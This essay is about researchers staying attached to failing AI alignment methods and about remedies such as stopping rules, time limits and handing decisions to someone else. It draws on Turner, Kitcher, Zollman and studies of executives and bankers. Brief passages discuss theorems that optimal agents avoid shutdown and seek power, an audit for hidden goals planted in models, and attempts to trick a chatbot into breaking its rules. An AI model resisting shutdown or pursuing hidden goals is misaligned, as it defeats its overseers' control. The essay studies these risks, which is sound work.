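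The three theorists who found the error in the prover-estimator theorem were new to debate. They had no earlier work on it to justify and could have left after pointing out the mistake, but they stayed to improve the method. This suggests that capable people can find the work worthwhile without past commitment to it, though the mathematics may have attracted these three more than the prospect of training safe AI systems did.

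### Alex Turner's changes of mind

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who later worked at Google DeepMind, has written about his own mistakes more fully than anyone in the five cases. During his doctorate he spent about four years on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for actions with large side effects, and nearly three on proving that AI systems would tend to seek power.

Turner's theorems concern optimal policies, the behaviour that earns the most reward possible. Suppose an agent can either allow someone to switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and pick one of three others. If the rewards for the four outcomes are random, the best outcome will be one of those three in 75 per cent of cases. So for most reward functions, the optimal policy is to avoid being switched off. Turner proved much more general versions of this, and a leading machine-learning conference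 selected two of his papers as spotlights.

Turner (2022), in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, wrote that he should have stopped both lines of work "way earlier". He had stayed with comfortable, clearly bounded problems because proving new theorems felt good, whether or not the theorems mattered. In 2019 Daniel Filan had recommended that he build a complete picture of the alignment problem, but Turner felt unready and told himself it made more sense to read more papers first. He later called this a rationalisation, and it is close to what Wentworth imagined Carol doing.

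Turner gave up hope in several older methods at about the time he became excited by a new theory he developed with Quintin Pope, though the theory didn't seem to contain any specific objection to those methods. He suspected that he had been clinging to them because he didn't want to admit how confused he was, and that he could admit his doubts once he had something else to hope for. If he is right about himself, the lack of an alternative can keep people attached to a method even when they have little to lose by leaving it. MIRI's leaders, however, gave up on their programme in 2020 without a replacement they believed in.

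One reader thought Turner was being too harsh about his own work on power-seeking. Turner replied that he couldn't imagine a future in which people credited that work with solving alignment. The reader could, because other researchers might build on Turner's definitions. The reader had also found the paper useful for explaining the danger to machine-learning researchers.

While Turner was still working on the theory, Richard Ngo told him in an online discussion that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because in anything like the real world they would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. Turner answered that studying idealised agents was a first step towards understanding real ones. He later added a note saying that Ngo had been right, and that not listening to him had been "a serious error" that made Turner's own work much less useful. He still thought the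 theorems were interesting, but as results about an AI system's internal goals rather than about the reward used to train it.

In March 2024 Turner made a more fundamental complaint, arguing in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) that alignment researchers had wrongly assumed that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. In his view, reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network during training, and nothing guarantees that the finished system will want reward. He said the assumption had led him to misdirect "thousands of hours" to proving theorems about power-seeking.

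Turner's regret may go too far. A reader asked him about training systems with reinforcement learning for a very long time, in varied settings, until they learn to pursue outcomes. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though he didn't think it would necessarily end in disaster. His *Intrinsic power-seeking* suggests that AI agents might come to want power for its own sake, as well as for what it helps them do. He had rejected his old argument but kept some of the worry behind it. MIRI similarly changed methods without changing its view of the danger, but Turner at least explained which step of his old argument he thought was wrong.

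In January 2023, shortly after switching to experimental work, Turner began working on steering vectors, which shift a model's activations in a chosen direction. After seeing one work in a few mazes, he wrote that the technique had a 60 per cent chance of being a big deal for language models. Dozens of papers followed, and he was proud of the prediction.

At DeepMind, he and Mark Kurzeja then tried to use steering vectors to make Google's Gemini models more truthful. They trained each vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised the score by 16 percentage points, while putting the same questions and answers in the prompt raised it by about 4. After Google updated the models, steering reached 92.6 per cent and prompting reached 95. The vector still improved the score by about as much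 as before, but the new model had become much better at learning from examples in the prompt.

The vector had also seemed to help on a second test, but somebody had reversed the labels, so wrong answers counted as right. The two researchers came to doubt that TruthfulQA measured truthfulness. They ended the project, called the result "largely negative" and published a list of checks that could have saved them time.

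Turner wrote that he noticed himself starting to make excuses, asked himself what hurt most, and realised it was losing a bet. He found it easier after he made himself say that he had been wrong and that Ryan Greenblatt, who had doubted the method, had been more right.

The result didn't rule out narrower uses for steering vectors. Turner thought they could have some, and was still excited about applying them selectively. Braun (2026) has since found that steering works on average but is unreliable for many behaviours, which also supports selective use. Turner's page at MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, still lists among his interests new ways of finding steering vectors and a mathematical version of the theory he developed with Pope.

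Turner seems to have given up his hopes for steering Gemini much faster than he gave up the theorems. He may have become better at noticing attachment, as he hoped in 2022, but the steering failure was also much easier to see. Ngo's objection to the theorems was an argument about abstractions, and Turner could answer it with another argument. He had no such answer when a simpler method scored 95 per cent and his scored 92.6.

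## What attachment does to a field's progress

Turner regretted the years he spent on theorems about power-seeking, but whether the field lost anything depends on what he would have done instead and on whether anyone else would have tested the idea.

Critics of attachment point out that alignment has few researchers, so anyone who stays with a method that has failed isn't working on one that might succeed. Its defenders reply that a good method can look bad for years. If everyone leaves as soon as the results are discouraging, nobody will find out which of the abandoned methods would have worked.

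Scientists who hold on to a losing theory sometimes turn out to be right. The geologist Alexander du Toit was right about continental drift, which he kept defending in the 1920s and 1930s although geophysicists seemed to have shown that it required impossibly large forces. Joseph Priestley and a few other chemists were wrong about phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. They still defended it in the 1790s, when almost everyone else had accepted Lavoisier's new chemistry. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), thought other scientists could be grateful to both Priestley and du Toit, because a stubborn minority makes sure a losing theory gets every chance to succeed.

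### Dividing people between two methods

Kitcher imagines that at noon on 23 April 1787, an experiment by Lavoisier lowered the probability that the phlogiston theory was right from 51 to 49 per cent. If every chemist worked on the more probable theory, they would all abandon phlogiston as soon as they heard the result. Each chemist's choice would be reasonable, but together their choices would be bad for chemistry, because nobody would be developing a theory that still had a 49 per cent chance of being right.

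A version with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 researchers can work on method A or method B. If n of them choose A, its chance of success is

0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

and B's chance follows the same formula with 0.3 in place of 0.6. The first few people on a method add the most and later ones add less and less. However many people join, A's chance never rises above 60 per cent or B's above 30. The two methods succeed or fail independently, and the field only needs one of them to work. (Kitcher assumed for simplicity that they couldn't both work, but said that dropping this assumption led to similar conclusions.)

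A researcher who asks only which method is better will choose A. If all 100 researchers do so, the field has a 60 per cent chance of success. If 40 of them stubbornly stay with B, A's chance of working falls only to 57 per cent, B has a 26 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one works is 68 per cent.

Now suppose that B cannot work, so the 40 people on it are wasting their time. The field's chance of success is then 57 per cent, less than 3 points lower than if all 100 worked on A. The loss is small because 60 people on A achieve nearly as much as 100 would.

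The result changes if each method can usefully absorb many more people. The right-hand column below replaces the 20 in both formulas with 100.

| Chance that the field succeeds (illustrative) | Extra people soon add little (20) | Extra people keep adding a lot (100) |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 on A | 60% | 38% |
| 60 on A and 40 on B | 68% | 34% |
| 60 on A and 40 on B, but B is dead | 57% | 27% |

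In the right-hand column, the field loses about 11 points by having 40 people on B if B is dead, and nearly 4 points even if it isn't. So some stubbornness does little harm when the leading method already has as many people as it can use, but a lot when that method is short of people.

The number of stubborn people also matters. In the left-hand column, the first ten people on B raise the field's chance from 60 to 64 per cent, about half of what all 40 achieve. If B is dead, those ten lower the chance by only about a quarter of a point. Having ten people on B is therefore worthwhile if the chance that B is still alive is above about 5 or 6 per cent. For 40 people, the threshold is about 23 per cent. This is a good argument for letting a few people persist with an unpopular method, but a much weaker one for keeping a large group on it.

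A very small group may achieve almost nothing, though. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass. In his formula, a method with a fraction x of the workforce it needs reaches 3x² − 2x³ of its potential. A method that needs 40 people therefore reaches half its potential with 20, but less than 3 per cent with four.

### How alignment researchers are spread

Applying this to alignment requires knowing how many people work on each method and how much one more person would add. McAleese's count gives a rough idea of the first. Of his roughly 600 technical researchers, only eight, a little over 1 per cent, were at organisations working on agent foundations. Counting by organisation misses people who work alone, as Demski was doing in 2024, but even five times as many researchers would be only about 7 per cent of the field.

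In the invented example, eight people would get a third of a method's potential if the constant is 20 and about 8 per cent if it is 100. If the method needed a critical mass of 40, they would get about 10 per cent. In all three cases, several more people would help the method a lot. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the field could spare them, because the other 590 or so people aren't all working on one thing. Nanda's team thought the field had put too many people on sparse autoencoders. If that's right, the field could have moved some of them without losing much. But other methods may be as short of people as agent foundations.

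The five cases don't clearly show how much adding people helps a method. Debate improved when three theorists joined, but MIRI's 2017 programme failed despite its hiring. The number of new people may matter less than whether they have skills the project lacked.

The effect of attachment also depends on the method. Attachment to agent foundations adds variety to the field's work, but attachment to the most popular method reduces it, because researchers stay where there are already plenty of others and leave other methods untried. Priestley and du Toit's argument supports only the first kind of attachment. Since popular methods have more people who can become attached to them, attachment may well do more to keep a field uniform than varied.

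### When stubbornness prevents a shared mistake

Kitcher assumed that researchers know roughly how promising each method is. In practice they have to learn this from experiments, and they can all reach the wrong conclusion. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how this might happen.

In the medical version of his model, doctors know that an old drug works for 50 per cent of patients. A new drug works for 50.1 per cent, but the doctors think the figure might be 49.9. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, she prescribes whichever drug she currently favours to all her patients, then uses Bayes's rule to update her belief from her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. She learns nothing from prescribing the old drug, because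 she already knows its success rate. If every doctor comes to favour the old drug, they all stop collecting evidence on the new one and never discover that it is better.

Because the drugs are so similar, a doctor who gives the new one to 1,000 patients will cure fewer than 500 of them about 46 per cent of the time, which makes it look worse than the old one. If all the doctors see each other's results, a run of bad luck can put them all off the new drug at once. If they sit in a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly. Some doctors keep using the new drug, and their later results can win the others back. Zollman found that groups that shared less information were right more often in some circumstances, but took longer to agree.

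In a later version of the model, the simulated researchers could be stubborn, starting with extreme beliefs that were harder to change, and this also kept both options in use for longer. But when researchers were both very stubborn and poorly informed about each other's results, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A field can therefore benefit from some stubbornness or some isolation but suffer from a lot of both.

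Medicine may have lost decades because too few researchers held on to the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers gave up the idea, and it stayed out of favour until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980. They won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005. Scholars have since questioned whether Palmer's study was the main reason the idea lost support.

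In Zollman's model, sharing less information helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the two options are almost equally good; otherwise it slows everyone down. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) showed this by rerunning the model with groups of four to 100 researchers, different amounts of data per round, and success rates for the better option of between 50.1 and 70 per cent. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination.

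This is because, if the new drug worked for 55 per cent of patients, fewer than one in 1,000 batches of 1,000 patients would make it look worse than the old one. Bad luck would hardly ever mislead anyone, so the group would not need protection from it. Pöyhönen, in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2017), used a different kind of model and also found that diversity helps only when the problem is hard enough.

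Parts of alignment research look like the hard case, where only a handful of people work on a method and the results are difficult to interpret. A few researchers who persist after one bad experiment may be useful there. DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with a linear probe was closer to the easy case, at least on the narrow question of which better detected harmful requests. The result was clear, and ignoring it would only have delayed the team.

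Rosenstock and colleagues warn against reading such models as direct advice. They think the models are mainly useful for identifying things that might happen in a real community and deserve further study. They also note that there are other ways to help a group solve a hard problem, without the drawbacks of reduced communication. Since the danger fades as researchers collect more data at a time, one remedy is to run bigger experiments before giving up on a method.

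The models also make stubbornness look better by assuming that a stubborn doctor still reports every result accurately. If stubborn people in real life favour the facts that fit their views, as Chamberlin thought, their colleagues get more data, but it is biased. People who persist in secret, as MIRI's staff did, don't help their colleagues either, because their colleagues don't see the results.

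### What happens when leading scientists die

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, leaders who are attached to their own ideas hold their fields back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019).

They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to collect other papers on the same topic, which gave them 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields in which similar scientists were still alive.

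After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, and roughly 38 per cent more of the papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's main topics but drew on newer ideas, and often didn't cite the dead scientist.

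Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs that the stars had kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on grant review panels at the main American funder, and only three had edited journals. It seems more likely that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. Newcomers also seemed rarer where the star's collaborators had held influential positions, but this was only a correlation.

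The study is good evidence that a dominant figure can discourage new approaches, but weaker evidence about attachment, which the researchers did not measure. A star who was willing to change her mind might discourage outsiders just as much. Azoulay and colleagues also mention earlier studies that found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

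Science did not clearly gain overall, either. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so they had moved effort from other topics. Azoulay and colleagues say leading figures may also help, for instance by giving a young field shared methods to build on, and they decline to draw policy conclusions.

They also warn against applying the results to fields that work differently. American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so a subfield that lost its leader could draw on a large pool of outsiders. Alignment has no pool of that size, although three outside theorists did improve debate despite Irving's prominence in it.

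### What a deadline changes

Many alignment researchers think they have limited time, and less time means less labour. Suppose, crudely, that one person working for five years achieves as much as five people working for one. Cutting the available time to a fifth then has the same effect as replacing 20 with 100 in the formulas, which moves the field from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one. Putting 40 people on B raises the chance of success from 60 to 68 per cent if the field has five years, but lowers it from 38 to 34 per cent if the field has one, even though B is an equally good method in both cases.

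Kitcher reached a similar conclusion about choosing between two rival theories. In his model, a community should work on both if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each of the two theories is true, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Having everyone work on one theory from the start is worth u₁ if it is true and −u₁ if it is false. Working on both and settling the matter later is worth u₂. If the probabilities are 55 and 45 per cent and p is 50 per cent, dividing the work is better than having everyone work on the favourite if u₂ is more than a fifth of u₁. If a deadline reduces u₂ to a tenth of u₁, everyone should work on the favourite, even though it is only slightly more likely to be true.

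Zollman's result supports the same conclusion, because a group that agrees slowly may reach the right answer too late. But a deadline can also be a reason to spread people out. Putting everyone on method A and turning to B if A fails works only when there is plenty of time. A field with little time should start both at once if it has enough people.

Nobody knows the deadline, and even within MIRI estimates differed by decades. It makes sense for a field this uncertain to keep a few people on slow methods, though most researchers should probably work on something that could be ready sooner.

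### Getting variety without attachment

A field needs people working on more than one method, but none of this shows that they must be attached to those methods. They can have other reasons to work on them. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists several things that keep a group's ideas varied for a while, including individual inertia, errors in communication and sparse social networks. The pivot penalty probably helps too, because it gives people a practical reason to stay with what they know.

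Ambition can have the same effect. Kitcher imagined scientists who care only about winning a prize. If one method is crowded, each person on it has little chance of winning, so some will do better by moving to a less promising method with fewer competitors. In the example with A and B, suppose that whenever a method works, one of its researchers, chosen at random, gets a prize. About 28 of the 100 would then choose B, and the field would have a 68 per cent chance of success, almost the same as with 40 stubborn people. Ambition alone doesn't draw people to a method that needs a critical mass, because the first person to move would be alone and achieve nothing. Kitcher noted that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole group to the new method.

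A researcher can also work on B because hardly anyone else does. She can believe that A is more likely to succeed and still think she would contribute more by working on B. She isn't attached to B, because the evidence supports her choice once she accounts for what others are working on. If B later became crowded, she would have a reason to leave, while an attached researcher would welcome the others.

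Funders could arrange this deliberately. A grantmaker who thinks B has a one-in-ten chance of being viable could pay ten people to work on it and tell them the aim is to keep the option open. This has clear advantages over relying on attachment. The funder can choose neglected methods, including ones nobody has had time to become attached to, and pay for enough people to reach a critical mass. It can also require them to publish results that go against the method, which attached researchers may be reluctant to do.

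But unlike attachment, funding can disappear for most of a method's researchers at once. Most of the main grantmakers' money comes from one foundation, whose staff could wrongly decide that the method isn't worth pursuing. The people most likely to continue would then be those who care about it too much to stop. Funding may also produce half-hearted work, if Mitroff's moon scientists were right that tedious research needs commitment.

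Alignment research depends heavily on one funder, so it probably gains something from having a few researchers who unreasonably refuse to give up on their methods. A field with several independent funders could get most of that benefit without such researchers. Alignment gains much less when the leaders of large teams refuse to give up, because they keep many other people working on the method too.

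## Stopping rules, time limits and a change of decision-maker

A team's leaders usually decide whether to continue with a method, and they are often the people who chose it. They can commit, before the results come in, to stopping under certain conditions, or they can let someone else decide. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from executives and bankers.

### How a stopping rule works

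A stopping rule, or kill criterion, is a condition agreed in advance under which a project will end. A usable rule specifies a measurable result, a date for measuring it and a person who will act on it. "We'll stop if the method isn't working" is too vague, because anyone who likes the method can say that it is just starting to work. Without a date, the team can keep postponing the measurement, and everyone may agree that the result was bad but carry on anyway if nobody is responsible for acting on it. A time-box is weaker because it sets only the period after which a project must show a result or face a review.

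Suppose Karl has stopped working on his lie detector and now leads a small interpretability project. His team has six months to build a tool that reads a model's activations and lists goals the model might be pursuing. A colleague outside the team then trains 40 models, each with a different hidden goal. Two equally skilled auditors, one with the tool and one without, each spend two hours on every model. On 31 March, Priya, who runs the lab's research but has no part in the project, compares how many hidden goals each auditor found.

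| Extra goals found with the tool | What Priya does |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Funds another six months, with a new rule |
| 4 to 9 | Orders one more test, of the same version of the tool, on 40 new models. She funds the project if the tool has found at least 12 extra goals across all 80 models, and otherwise ends it |
| 3 or fewer | Ends the project and gives the team two weeks to write up the result |

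Priya ends the project if the test hasn't taken place by 31 March. If the delay had nothing to do with the team, such as a delay from a computer failure, she allows two more weeks.

The middle row is needed because luck can affect the result of a test this small. Suppose the auditor without the tool finds half the goals. If the tool is useless, the auditor with it will still find 4 to 9 more about 20 per cent of the time. If the tool raises the success rate from 50 to 75 per cent, the first test will be ambiguous about 39 per cent of the time. Over both tests, a useless tool would survive about 4 per cent of the time and the good one about 90 per cent.

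The rule also defines in advance what counts as an ambiguous result, so Karl cannot claim that two extra goals are ambiguous. But setting the numbers requires a judgement about what improvement is worth having. A tool that raised the success rate only to 60 per cent would lose its funding about seven times in ten, so Priya needs to decide beforehand whether she would want such a tool.

### Experiments with executives

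Karl probably shouldn't set these numbers himself. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior executives to decide whether to continue with failing new products, and found a strong bias towards continuing. They tested five remedies. Giving the executives better information or having them choose their own stopping rules at launch did little. Committing them at launch to a predetermined rule worked much better. Bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked slightly better still, although no remedy removed the bias completely.

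This is discouraging for researchers who set their own deadlines, as Ngo did for agent foundations. One possible explanation is that people who expect success choose lenient rules, or feel free to change a rule they wrote. But an outsider who sets the rule, such as Priya, may not know what the tool could realistically achieve. Karl could propose the test and Priya could set the thresholds before seeing any results, though the experiments didn't test that compromise.

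It also matters who the new person is. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, considered three reasons why managers might persist with a failing product. A manager might see that the news is bad but continue in order to save face. She might misread the news because she made the first decision. Or she might misread it just because she already believed in the product, whoever had decided to launch it. Their experiment varied the managers' involvement in the launch, their initial optimism, and how badly the product then did.

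In Staw's experiment, students gave a failing division more money when they had chosen it themselves. Biyalogorsky and colleagues found that managers escalated their commitment even when they had not been involved in the first decision, mainly because those who started out optimistic gave their optimism too much weight when the bad news came. If they are right, six months of hearing how exciting Karl's tool is would make Priya a poor choice of decision-maker. Somebody who has formed no view of the tool would be better, but may be hard to find in a field of several hundred people.

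Two of the researchers behind the 1997 experiments later found a situation in which it was better to keep the original decision-maker. In Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, some managers saw the project from the start as a real option, a modest payment now for the right to decide later whether to invest more. When bad news came, these managers judged it to be worse and more important than other managers did, and they were less likely to escalate.

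This suggests that Karl might make the decision reasonably well himself if the lab had approved his project as six months of work to find out whether the tool helps auditors, because he would have been waiting for the test from the start. If the lab had approved it as "building the tool", he might treat a bad test result as a setback along the way.

Experiments don't always find escalation, though. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek ran seven comparisons on advertising and product design with 365 people. They found little evidence that participants reinvested more in projects that were doing poorly than in projects that were doing well. A lab may therefore adopt a remedy for escalation without having the problem.

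### Companies that build stopping into their process

Many companies divide product development into stages separated by "gates", where a manager approves the next stage or cancels the project. *Escalation of Commitment in NPD and Cost Saving IT Projects* (2019) analysed 820 real projects over four and a half years. Managers who had approved a project at one gate were more likely to approve it at the next than managers seeing it for the first time. The managers who had approved it before may have known more about it, and some of their later approvals may have been right. Among projects that had passed the first gate, large ones were also more likely than small ones to pass the next.

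Gates can fail even when a company uses them for this purpose. At the former phone maker Sony Ericsson, *Stage-Gate Escalation* found that uncertainty early in a project made the business case hard to refute. Later, when people could have checked the business case, they were concentrating on finishing the product and tended not to update it. Revising it downwards drew more of the organisation's attention to the project, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Data from a second company showed the same pattern.

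An alignment team could go through the same sequence. At the first review, a new method has no results that could count against it, and by the third, the team is busy making it work on a larger model. Karl's rule avoids this because the lab agreed to the decisive test at the start and someone else runs it.

### Bankers and their bad loans

Bank records provide better evidence about changing the decision-maker, because they cover real money over many years. A bank that expects a borrower not to repay should set money aside for the loss (a provision) and eventually write the loan off, but an executive who approved the loan may prefer to wait. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When senior executives left, the banks made larger provisions and wrote off more bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict departures,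 so bad loans don't seem to have simply driven the executives out.

*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* adds a check from India, where some chief executives left only because they had reached retirement age. Their successors also made larger provisions and lent less. But new executives can gain from declaring losses early, because they can blame their predecessor and later results will look better. A researcher who takes over Karl's project could likewise gain by declaring it a mess.

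*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) describes a remedy that partly backfired. When a borrower's risk rating became bad enough, the bank watched the loan more closely and might give it to a different officer. This seemed to reduce overcommitment to bad loans, but it also gave officers a reason to avoid a rating that bad, and they became reluctant to admit that a borrower was getting into trouble. If Karl loses his project whenever he reports a bad score, he has the same reason to delay the test or choose an easier one.

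Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They studied a multinational bank's business in Argentina, where loan officers rated each borrower every month on a scale from 1, the safest, to 5. The bank recommended that officers keep a borrower for no more than about three years. During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same companies, and less informative to the bank. In the third year, as the officers expected to hand over the borrower, the optimism disappeared.

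At the end of the second year, borrowers rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The officers' ratings improved even when the officer ended up keeping the borrower, so expecting a successor was enough. Ratings that a computer produced from financial data showed no such pattern.

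Hertzberg and colleagues traced this to officers' careers. An officer who downgraded a borrower in her third year went on to manage about 15 per cent fewer companies. If she didn't report the problem and her successor did, the damage to her career was two to four times as great. The successor lost nothing by reporting bad news in the first six months, because nobody blamed her for it.

The two banking studies are consistent if the effect of a handover depends on what triggers it. Loan officers in the first study could keep a loan by hiding bad news, while those in Argentina had to hand theirs over on a fixed schedule, whatever they reported. A lab could therefore set a date for someone outside the team to examine a method, and keep to it even if everything seems to be going well. Karl would then have a reason to report the tool's faults before Priya found them.

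### Why researchers differ from bankers

A loan officer who hides a problem can expect her successor to discover it, because the loan will eventually be repaid or default. But someone who takes over an alignment method may work on it for years without learning whether it would be safe to rely on. The threat of exposure is therefore strongest for projects like Karl's, which end in a test with a known answer, and weak for theories about systems that don't exist yet.

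Replacing a researcher is also more disruptive than replacing a loan officer. Much of what Karl knows about his tool isn't written down, and judging by the pivot penalty, his replacement would probably do weaker work for a while. But the lab can get much of the benefit by replacing only the person who decides whether the project continues. Karl can keep building the tool while Priya decides whether to fund it, and if she ends the project, he can take his skills to a related one.

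The executives in the experiments also judged products by expected profit, which their companies had an agreed way to measure. Two alignment researchers can agree on every result and still disagree about whether a method is worth another year of work, as Marks and the DeepMind team did about sparse autoencoders. A new decision-maker may be less biased than the method's inventor but have no better measure to use. If a team already knows what would count as failure, the experiments support changing the decision-maker, but they are much less useful for deciding what to measure.

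### Preregistration and registered reports

Scientists in other fields have a more familiar way to commit themselves in advance, called preregistration. They publicly record their hypothesis and how they will analyse the data before they look at the results, so they can't quietly try ten analyses and report the one that worked. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan before the study and agrees to publish the result however it turns out, provided the researchers follow the plan.

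Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, for example when repeating someone else's study, and this could explain some of the gap. Still, it is much more likely that many negative results were never published than that psychologists are right 96 per cent of the time.

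Preregistration commits a researcher to a way of analysing a study, but not to quitting if the method fails. Karl could preregister ten studies of his tool, publish ten negative results and begin an eleventh. His colleagues would know the truth about the tool, but he would still be spending his time on it. A stopping rule would have ended the work much sooner.

But it would not work well without a fixed analysis. If Karl could decide after the test that six of the 40 models had been "unfair", he could turn a gain of two into a gain of four and earn a second test. Statisticians also use "stopping rule" for a decision about when to stop collecting data, and Karl's project needs one too. If he could keep adding models until the tool was 12 goals ahead, even a useless tool would almost certainly pass eventually.

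Registered reports might also make quitting easier, because a failed method does less harm to a researcher's career if she knows that a journal will publish her negative result. Registered reports suit a decisive test better than the early months of a project, when nobody yet knows what to test. A time limit is more practical for those months.

### Time-boxes and failed projects in alignment

DeepMind's interpretability team usually limits exploration to two weeks, and aims to drop any direction that shows no "signs of life" by then. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers can follow their curiosity during that period, but should stop at least every few days to ask what they have found and whether they are in a rabbit hole. At the end, they look for a proxy task on which their insight makes a measurable difference. They may choose the task after they have the insight,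 so it checks the insight but doesn't test a prediction made in advance.

The team advises researchers to set the period beforehand and, when it ends, to talk to somebody outside the project. If they still have no proxy task but want to continue, they should set a limit for the extension too, and extend only once. The team warns that people can otherwise lose many months. Researchers who go through several rounds without confirming anything interesting should consider switching to work that starts from a proxy task.

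This approach sets a firm date, unlike Karl's rule, but is vaguer about the result required, and the outsider can advise the team but can't end a project. That is probably enough for two weeks' work, since a formal test might take longer than the project. The two exploratory projects the team describes after giving this advice both found something, so they provide little evidence of how strictly the team drops projects that don't.

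A two-week limit also doesn't help a team decide when to leave a whole research agenda. Researchers could abandon a different idea about sparse autoencoders every two weeks and still be working on sparse autoencoders three years later. DeepMind's team would have needed a second, longer limit to notice in 2024 how little it was learning about sparse autoencoders.

The team itself gives a counterexample to short time limits. In a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, researchers wanted to know what the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. They tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. Eventually they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character, which led to measurable questions, such as whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. The project might have gone nowhere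 if they had insisted on such questions at the start.

DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group can relax the limits because the group has very good research taste and early access to new models that hardly anyone has studied. An outsider can easily check the early access, but taste is harder to use as a criterion because a researcher attached to a method is likely to think he has good taste too.

A fixed-term fellowship can act as a time limit on a method. When it ends, the researcher has to find another post or grant anyway, and can change methods without announcing that the old one failed. But she also needs results to show by then, which may push her towards a safe problem like the one Wentworth's Bob chose. Research funders can also rotate their staff. DARPA, an American defence research agency, usually employs its programme managers for three to five years, so someone who did not start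 a programme may have to decide whether to renew it. The banking studies give some reason to expect that this helps, though a new manager may also drop good work because it was her predecessor's.

None of the cases described so far had a complete published stopping rule. Redwood had a measure but no threshold, Ngo had a date but no measure, and MIRI stated no measure, threshold or date for its 2017 programme. These cases therefore can't show how an alignment team behaves when its own published rule requires it to stop.

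Some individuals publish what didn't work. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, Boris the Brave (2025) announced a write-up of sabbatical projects that had "failed fast", with mostly negative results. The sabbatical also produced work he considered useful. Being open about failure is probably easier on a sabbatical than when a grant renewal depends on success.

Employers and funders could change that by rewarding people for stopping projects when they should. *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) found that firms which drop projects during development run more projects than firms which don't, tend to have managers for the whole portfolio, and give people incentives to abandon projects efficiently. These are only associations, but having other projects ready probably makes it easier to see how else a failing project's resources could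 be used. A former head of Kodak labelled one team's product idea "the world's fastest failure" and called the team successful for rightly ending it.

### What these remedies can destroy

Any short deadline would end most theoretical work. Suppose a theory has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and even a sound theory has only a 5 per cent chance of producing a visible result in its first year. A year without results should lower the 20 per cent only to about 19, so a one-year rule would end the project on almost no evidence. If a sound theory has a 70 per cent chance of producing a visible result within five years, five years without one should lower the 20 per cent to about 7. A five-year rule would then be reasonable, although people who expect dangerous AI within three years may object that they can't wait that long.

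Theorists can sometimes agree on an earlier sign of progress, such as proving a particular theorem or getting an outside mathematician to confirm that their work has cleared up a particular confusion. Such a sign wouldn't show that the theory will help align an AI system, but it would be better than asking the researchers whether they feel less confused.

A project with a good idea can also miss its deadline because too little was invested in it early on. *Get fat fast* (2010) describes this in software projects. Managers keep early investment low until a project has proved itself, but they underestimate the work and overestimate how quickly they can assemble a team. The few people on the project fall behind and some leave, so the team misses its first deadline and the delay carries over into the next stage. Managers conclude that the idea was bad and cancel the project. Spending slightly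 more at the start could have saved some of these projects. A funder who gives one alignment researcher six months and then asks for results may make the same mistake.

Some people worry that admiration for quitting has gone too far. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed the Center for Effective Aid Policy, a charity whose closing announcement had received 538 karma, the forum's measure of approval. The writer had no strong opinion on whether the charity should have closed, but feared that people would give up too soon on projects with a small chance of a very large success, including in AI safety. A project with a 20 per cent chance of such success will usually look like a failure early on.

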